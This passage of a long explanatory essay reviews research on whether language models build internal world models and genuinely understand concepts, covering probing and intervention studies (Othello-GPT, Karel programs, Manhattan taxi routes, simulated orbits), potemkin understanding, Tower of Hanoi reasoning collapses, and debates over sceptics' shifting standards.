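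A successful probe alone proves little. A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand doesn't use this information, and a model may likewise not use what a probe finds. The inference may also happen in the probe rather than the model. If the model's activity recorded only the words of the story, a powerful enough probe could learn to work out from them whether the stove was on, and the researchers would wrongly credit the model. A failed probe isn't decisive either, because the model may represent the fact in a form that nobody thought to look for.

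An intervention is an experiment that changes a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as predicted. In the kitchen example, researchers would leave the story unchanged, change the activity that goes with a lit stove to the activity that goes with an unlit one, and check whether the model stops writing that someone turns the stove off. The prediction has to be specific because almost any damage to a network changes what it writes. If the prediction comes true, the model was using the information about whether the stove was lit.

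### Othello without a board

Much of this research goes back to *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as "C5" or "F4", with no mention of a board, colours or rules. A computer had picked the moves at random from the legal ones, so the lists contain no strategy.

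After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing whole games doesn't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time in games it couldn't have seen.

Information about the colour of every disc helps in predicting legal moves this well. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network, compared with about 26% on an untrained one.

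Li and colleagues then changed the network's activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. If the network uses the board the probe reads to choose its moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. They took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves on that board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves they left out. The edit reduced these errors from an average of 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked equally well on 1,000 boards that the network can't have had stored responses to, because no legal game could reach them. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

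A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black discs from white ones. When a linear probe instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), it got 99.6% of the squares right. This encoding makes sense in hindsight, since the rules are the same for both players. It also made the edits much simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activity in each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

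A linear probe is far too simple to replay a game and flip the discs, which largely removes the worry that the probe was computing the board state itself. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the features were very similar across models.

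### One board or many small rules?

An Othello network could work out the state of the board with a general procedure for flipping discs, or with many rules that each cover a few squares. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 and colleagues, which found "bags of heuristics" and no coherent world model in one such network.

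Nanda and colleagues had already found that Othello-GPT identifies empty squares almost perfectly within its first layer, just from which squares appear in the list of moves, since a square outside the centre is empty if nobody has played on it. They also found that the network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, and this becomes more common as the board fills up. By then most of the empty squares may be legal moves, so a cruder rule might be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

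Vafa and colleagues tested what Othello networks could easily learn next. They gave boards arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, and retrained a network on 100 labelled examples. They then checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. The Othello-trained network was worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 against 0.84, and it tended to give the same label to boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers retrained networks to output the full board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

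This is good evidence that predicting moves teaches a network mainly what matters for predicting moves, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent the board. In the same paper, Othello training helped a transformer learn to tell which player had more discs, which depends on the whole board, raising its accuracy from 75% to 96%.

The small rules are also compatible with a world model. A representation of the board built from hundreds of local rules is still a world model if later steps in the network use it to choose moves, and the edits show that they do. But the rules are evidence that the network has not learned the general principle of the game. If its rules cover particular squares, there is no reason to expect them to work on a larger board.

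### Robot programs with the wrong meanings

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, addressed the worry about probes more directly. They used a version of Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid, with five commands that move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. It never showed where the robot was in between. After training on 500,000 of these texts, the network wrote a correct program for 92% of new sets of grids.

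While the network was writing a program, Jin and Rinard used probes to read where the robot would be at that point, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes did fairly well, but the network might have stored only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's state from them.

To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the network's activity the same and changed what the commands meant. One version swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". Another changed the meanings of all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the robot's new situation from the old activity. If the activity contained only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones. The table gives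 the accuracy of each kind of probe, averaged over the three facts.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, so the network's activity must contain more than a list of commands. The larger gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because when all five commands change, four of them turn the robot, compared with two in the real language, which may make its direction harder to track. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and there the gap is only about two to six points. Still, this gap widened over the second half of training as the network got better at writing correct programs, as one would expect if it was learning what the commands do.

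The two-layer probe did almost as well with the wrong meanings as with the right ones. The worry was justified, because a probe of that size can evidently do much of the interpreting itself.

Jin and Rinard also suggest, on thin evidence, that the network represents what it "intends" to write next. Their best probe read the robot's situation two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, but assuming that nothing would change was right 75.6% of the time. One command ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe. Although they call their method an intervention, they changed the language and left the network's activity alone. The experiment can therefore show what information the activity contains, but not that the network uses it to write programs.

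### From place names to the capital of Texas

Both of these networks learned tiny artificial languages. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of the real world in Llama 2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of places and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude. The plotted results formed a recognisable map of the world. They did the same for time, using inputs such as the names of historical figures.

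So the models' representations of place names contain a good deal of geographic information. But people tend to mention neighbouring places together, so a network that learned only where words appear in text might well form a map of those places as a by-product. Probing can't establish whether the model uses the map when someone asks which of two cities is further north.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a technique called circuit tracing, which follows how one part of a network's activity leads to another. They examined how one of the company's Claude models names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that activity for Dallas led to activity for Texas, which then led to "Austin", so the model was not simply producing a word that often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

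Because the researchers predicted how the answer would change, this is much stronger evidence than a probe could give. It rules out the explanation that the answer came only from a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin". Keller and Eisenmann count such findings as evidence that symbol-like representations can emerge in a network that wasn't explicitly designed or trained to have them.

One traced answer doesn't show how often a model reasons in steps, and the model may have direct associations as well. What the activity for Texas represents is also debatable. It has the right connections to Dallas, Austin and the idea of a capital, which is most of what conceptual role theory requires. Someone who agrees with Harnad could say that the model moved between symbols in a sensible order, and that nothing in the experiment connects any of those symbols to Texas itself.

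### Good directions from a bad map

So far the evidence has mostly favoured world models. The best-known evidence against them comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first explain why a network that always makes legal moves may represent nothing about the game. Their example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

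They then trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each text listed a starting point, a destination and directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random routes that eventually reached the destination. Nearly every next turn that all three networks predicted was legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

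But if two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both. The first network treated such pairs alike only about 10% of the time, and even the network trained on random routes did so only half the time. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that this last network's routes implied. It contained streets in impossible directions and others that needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the network wasn't simply following a good map with occasional slips.

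The networks also handled detours badly. When Vafa and colleagues forced a different legal turn on 1% of moves, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. At 10% of moves, it was below 10%. The network trained on random routes did far better, and still completed about three quarters of its routes when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns at random.

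Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, September 2026) examined the internal activity of the same networks and found that the one trained on random routes has an accurate map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they chose pairs of intersections next to a destination that required different turns to reach it. When they changed the represented position from one intersection to the other, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used a random intersection instead.

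Beckmann and colleagues found that the model gave directions implying such a strange map because it sometimes loses track of where the taxi is. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current one is weak, the signal for another can override it. The model then picks a turn that is legal at the other intersection but may be illegal at the current one. This happens mainly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

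That also helps explain why the map looked worse than one with random errors. A driver who has a perfect map but mistakes one corner for another will make systematically wrong turns, and anyone who reconstructed her map from those turns would add streets that don't exist.

In the hardest detour test, the edits raised the success rate only from 63% to 72%. For the other two networks, the original verdict seems to have been right, as the next table shows. The first column of numbers comes from the 2024 study, and the other two columns come from Beckmann and colleagues.

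| Routes in training | Score for treating equivalent routes alike | Intersections identified reliably | Correct next intersection read after a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The network that almost always found the shortest route had a poor map, while the one whose routes wandered had a good one, so the quality of a network's directions is not a reliable guide to what it represents. The 2024 study found the same with Othello. The network trained on random games did well on these tests and handled forced moves almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed at once. Random games include many unusual positions, where copying the habits of good players is not enough.

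The taxi network trained on random routes is also a counterexample to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's contrast between remembering New York and having only statistics about tokens. It learned only from which tokens follow which, but it formed a map that it uses to choose its turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tested full-size language models on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed were consistent only about 21% of the time. Its perfect score on the puzzles had hidden this failure. Given the taxi case, though, we shouldn't infer that GPT-4 had no representation of the seats. It may have had one and used it unreliably, and outside researchers can't check because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights.

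### Orbits without gravity

A network might represent where things are without representing why they move. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately because he knew that they travel in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn only the ellipses or gravity as well.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions, which it did almost perfectly. They then retrained it to output the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

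m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented masses and distances should have found this easy. Its answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted them, and repeated this for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all of them absurd. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. A very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law all five times, so the task itself was not to blame.

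The result shows that we can't assume a network has discovered gravity just because it predicts orbits perfectly. It doesn't show what the network learned instead, or whether a different network would have done better.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring points had no more in common than the tokens for two distant ones, so the network had to learn which points were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

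Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network that had access to 100 earlier positions learned something like Kepler's approach. Linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. When a network had access to only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the probes could read the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws, but too few to fit an ellipse easily.

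However, Liu and colleagues used only probes. Their planets also all orbited a body of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A network that computed various functions of position might therefore encode the force without using it. An edit like the ones in the taxi study could settle this. If the network calculates with forces, increasing the represented force should bend the predicted orbit inwards.

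The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits better. Training rewards prediction, so it doesn't favor representing gravity when fitting a curve works better. But the dimensions of the ellipse are facts about the orbit, even though they don't explain it. A network that represents them represents more than the list of coordinates, so in this case a pattern in the data is also a fact about the world.

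Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of their test to three leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt labelled the numbers "outcomes", without identifying them as forces. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the test mainly measured whether they would recognise when to apply it. A model could represent the law perfectly well and still fail, though such a failure matters to anyone who hopes to use these models in science.

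### Using a map and making one

In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello results as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that a language model's world model can be real, meaningful and useful for reasoning, and asks what else follows from having one.

Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they would give the same answer to every possible question about those places. If both then received a complete list of the connections between six other places, one might draw a new map while the other kept using the old one. Questions about the original places could not have revealed this difference.

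In the same way, the edits to Othello-GPT show that it can apply its representation of the board to Othello games it has never encountered. They don't show that the trained network could work out the board of a different game, because it formed its representation during training, which ended before the tests.

A prompt to a full-size language model, by contrast, can describe a situation that was never in its training text. The model may then have to build a representation of that situation while processing the prompt, with no change to its weights. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can do this but sometimes fail to use the new representation when a task requires it.

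## What do models' successes and failures on tests show?

If a model forms the right representation but doesn't use it, it will fail questions it had the means to answer. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A student with a fever, for example, may do badly in an exam on material she knows well.

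Most arguments about what models understand start from their performance, but neither a correct answer nor a silly mistake settles the question. A model can answer correctly by using a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers on the test but not elsewhere. It can also fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding, such as a limit on how much it can write.

### Shortcuts and obstacles

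One psychological test shows both problems. In the test's story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the person taking the test has to say what she thinks is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on published tests of this kind, which its training text probably contained. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label would fool her, which suggests that it had learned how such stories usually end. But a 2025 study found that many of these errors went away when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. The models could keep track of what the woman believed but had failed to work out that she could see the popcorn, which is a different failure of understanding from the one the test was designed to detect.

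The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf think researchers watch for shortcuts much more carefully than for obstacles. They call the result anthropocentric bias and describe two forms. One is assuming that a model that fails must lack the competence, which overlooks obstacles that a person wouldn't face. The other is denying a model's competence because it doesn't get the answer the way people do.

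In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 visual puzzles to look for both problems. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when it received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. People, who saw pictures, got 73%.

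The researchers also asked for the rule, and the responses showed that accuracy overstated the models' ability when the puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as pictures. In one puzzle, a person's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the code number of their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours, took the one with the second-lowest code number, and happened to be right. When the models received pictures instead of numbers, o3's accuracy fell to about 6%, or 29% if it could run code, but a substantial share of the rules that models wrote for the pictures were the intended ones.

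Beger and colleagues count an unintended rule as a mismatch with how people think, not as an error. Marking a model down for that alone would be the second form of anthropocentric bias, since sorting is a natural way to handle numbers. A better reason to mark it down is that a rule about colour codes fails when someone swaps red and blue.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly, and will also get her own haikus wrong in the same way. A few questions are therefore enough to find her out. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this into a definition. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that sorts every possible example into correct and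 incorrect, and *f*\* is the right one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is an interpretation that a person might have, and *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

The guarantee covers only interpretations that people might have. If a model can misunderstand a concept in some other way, it can answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

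Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to apply the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
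| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

The online post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* makes two objections. One is that the researchers inflated the numbers in the first row by doubling the error rate so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. Correcting for guessing is reasonable, but it makes judging look like the hardest task, even though the models made the fewest errors on it.

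The other, more serious objection is that people can also define concepts they can't apply, which is why game theory teachers set exercises. Mancoridis and colleagues never gave the tasks to people. They looked through the models' mistakes and judged that nobody who understood the concepts would make them. But they also tried a harder keystone, in which a model had to judge several examples correctly as well as give the definition, and the models that passed did only slightly better on further examples. This result is better evidence than the headline figure because it doesn't assume that a correct definition shows understanding.

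Some of the concepts, such as rhyme, are also harder for a model than for a child because the model receives tokens, which don't show a word's sound or even its spelling. This can't explain the mistakes in game theory.

In a further test, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about a third of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2% of the time. An automated version had models write new questions, answer them and grade the answers. In the paper's illustration, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then graded its answer as wrong. The method counts this as a misunderstanding, and it would count a careless grading slip the same way.

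Later models are still inconsistent on some of these tasks. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.89 at accepting examples they had just written. But when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, a score that is hard to distinguish from chance.

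The critical post described self-disagreement as an interesting way to measure "deep understanding". Mancoridis and Hitzig give a reason to doubt this. In a set of medical cases, the models that agreed with themselves more often were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified. A model can agree with itself by making the same mistake each time, such as always confusing the same two drugs.

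The argument about keystones applies to failures as well as successes, though the paper doesn't stress this. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, then passing or failing an exam tells us less about a model than about a person. A person who can't answer an easy question usually can't answer the hard ones either. Nobody has shown that this holds for models, and the dispute about a children's puzzle suggests that it doesn't.

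### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero on larger ones, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning before answering, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. The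 paper concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that generalises.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply mostly written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, blamed the tests for the models' failures. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with three seats and six or more pairs, but the models still scored zero for not solving it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves and would take over 300,000 tokens, while the models could write at most about 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he admitted that he had run few trials.

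The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version, along with towers of more than 12 disks. The objection about length doesn't account for the collapse itself, because a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,500 tokens and the models typically made an illegal move after about 40 moves. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well below the limit and suggests that models stop early to avoid a long answer. Stopping early would explain why a list of moves was unfinished, but not why it contained an illegal move.

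Other researchers removed the length problem and still saw the collapse. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it began to fail at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that two other models collapsed at seven or eight disks, though none of their answers had been cut short.

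The results for River Crossing were different. Given only solvable puzzles, Gemini got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats but struggled with five pairs and three seats. The five-pair puzzle requires a search, while the 100-pair puzzle is long but easy because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across.

### Slips and sticking points

A sudden collapse looks like the point where understanding runs out, but small slips can produce one too. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its slips are independent, it will finish eight disks 77% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time. Real errors don't follow this rule very well, because they are related to one another. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a different one from the assumption that small inaccuracies build up as a network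 works through a long text, until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. If one of them, roughly the number of ways to go wrong, is 2, it becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r·c²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is the amount of noise. Suppose that *r* is 0.0001. Accuracy is then 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. This looks like a collapse, although the model handles each move in the same way throughout.

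Raju and Netrapalli gave three models an explicit method for the Tower of Hanoi and asked for the first *c* moves. Accuracy fell along the predicted curve, and they concluded that the cause was accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. The good fit shows that the collapse in accuracy isn't evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation, because the curve has two adjustable numbers.

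*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system called a model separately for each move, gave it only the information needed for that move, and sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. Fairly small models without training in long reasoning were good enough. These models could therefore make every kind of move the puzzle requires, but alone they couldn't avoid mistakes for long enough to finish it.

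*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found a different kind of failure in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. The prompt included the best strategy, and on most moves the models almost never went wrong. In a few positions, though, o4-mini chose the wrong move more than half the time, so taking a vote among its answers only confirmed the mistake. GPT-5.2 had such positions too, but they mostly differed between models. A model that reliably misapplies a rule in one particular position looks more like a pupil who can subtract except when there is a zero on top than like one who has made a careless slip.

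The model often got past these sticking points when it had to work out the next eight moves instead of one. With this change and some voting, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 pieces on each side, which take 323 moves, in 80% of attempts. The models in the Apple study had failed with four on each side, though they had no such help. Without it, later models have improved more unevenly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. On a puzzle about pouring water between jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level, and none passed the fifth.

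Shojaee and colleagues defend testing models without tools by comparing a model that writes a program to a student who uses software to do her integrals. They add that, as Searle's Chinese room illustrates, one can use tools effectively without comprehension. But if Searle is right, a model that listed all 255 moves without tools would understand nothing either, so his argument can't be a reason to prefer a test without tools to one that allows them.

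Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi may mostly test a model's memory, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, while listing the moves mostly tests how careful the model is. A better test of understanding would ask for a method of solving an unpublished puzzle.

### New theorems and paid work

In November 2026, AI helped settle some famous open problems in mathematics. It was used to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) discussed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*. The proof passed the proof checker Lean, so the result doesn't depend on how clever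 the text sounds to a reader.

People who say that models have "only statistics" may mean several things, and these results refute some of them. One is that a model finds the stored passage that best fits the question and repeats it. No passage contained these proofs, because nobody had found them. (An imaginary machine with a stored reply to every possible question would be another matter.)

A more careful version of the claim is that models recombine stored passages so that each piece fits its neighbours, whether or not the argument holds. Suppose such a system wrote 100-step proofs, and each step had an even chance of following from the ones before. About one proof in 10³⁰ would be valid. A checker that rejected each invalid step at once would make valid proofs far easier to produce, but nearly all valid steps bring a proof no closer to its conclusion. The system would still need a way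 to choose the promising steps, and copying what people usually write next wouldn't identify them for a problem that everyone had failed to solve.

The disproof is a recombination in a looser sense, since it combines definitions and methods that people already had. Almost every proof by a mathematician does the same, so recombination in this sense is no reason to deny that models understand.

Scores have also risen quickly on two tests outside mathematics. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) consists of very hard questions from many academic fields. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The latest scores come from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

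| Test | Best score when the test came out | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2%, with tools |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% |

The exam score does less to rule out recall than the freelance projects do. Its questions have short answers, many have been public since early 2025, and a model with tools may be able to look things up. The freelance projects bear more directly on potemkin understanding, because a client wants finished work, not a definition. A model that could only describe good work would score close to zero. Still, Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, and we can't tell from the score whether it misunderstood those jobs or understood them and made mistakes.

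These results don't refute other sceptical views. Searle could memorise the program that disproved the Hirsch conjecture and carry out every step without learning any geometry. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's sentences mean nothing because no intention is behind them, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't test for intentions. Someone who agrees with Harnad can still say that nothing connects the model's symbols to things, although it is unclear what a word like "polyhedron" would need to be connected to.

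Test results bear on only part of Titus's position. The claim that models track only where people put their words is hard to reconcile with a model producing a proof that no one had written before. But Titus also requires that the meanings of a model's internal states help explain what it does, which no test score can establish.

Bender and Koller predicted that their octopus would eventually reveal its lack of understanding, which gave people a way to test their argument. A sceptic who says that a model might prove any theorem and do any job without understanding makes no such prediction. Performance therefore can't refute this view, but the view no longer helps to explain why models perform well or badly.

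### When a standard changes

Sceptics who respond to each new success by asking for more seem to be changing their standard unfairly. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a small study of this by Yibo Meng and colleagues, who followed 16 philosophers for three years. They interviewed the philosophers about AI and had them rate philosophical answers without knowing who or what had written them. The philosophers came to recognise that AI was formally competent, but also "sharpened the boundaries" around what they regarded as real philosophical thinking, and put more weight on understanding, embodiment and responsibility.

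In the blind ratings, however, the philosophers credited AI's answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. In the interviews, they still denied that AI had any philosophical standing. Meng and colleagues call this a failure to adjust expectations to performance. They also suggest a more charitable reading, that AI prompted the philosophers to work out what they had always valued in philosophy. Weinberg suspects that both readings are partly right.

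Changing a standard after a machine has met it can be reasonable. Ullman had a good reason to make the bag transparent, because the old test allowed a shortcut. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and chess computers showed that it doesn't. In both cases we can say what was wrong with the old standard without mentioning that a machine had met it. It also helps to ask whether we would apply the new standard to people. Few people have proved a theorem, so a sceptic who demands original mathematics before granting that a model understands English is holding the model to a higher standard than she applies to people.

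Some of the philosophers' new boundaries do better than others by this measure. Responsibility is sensible to care about, since we expect it of people, and it has nothing to do with how good an answer is. A philosopher who denies AI standing because it lacks responsibility can rate its answers as original without contradicting herself. But if she had said that AI could never be original, her own ratings are evidence against that claim, and it would be evasive to reply that originality was never the point.

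Defenders of models can also make their view untestable by treating every success as evidence of competence and every failure as only a slip in performance. Pushkin and Abbé's sticking points are valuable partly because they are failures that noise alone doesn't explain.

Either side can best protect its judgment by deciding before a test what would count as evidence of understanding. According to Meng and colleagues, the philosophers considered a willingness to question one's own conceptual framework, among other things, irreducibly human. Someone who believes this could describe what such questioning looks like in a written answer, then look for it in answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

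## What would have to happen inside a model for it to understand?

A test score doesn't show how a model produced its answers. The best-known argument that how it produced them matters is about an imaginary machine that could pass any test of conversation.

### A machine that looks up its replies

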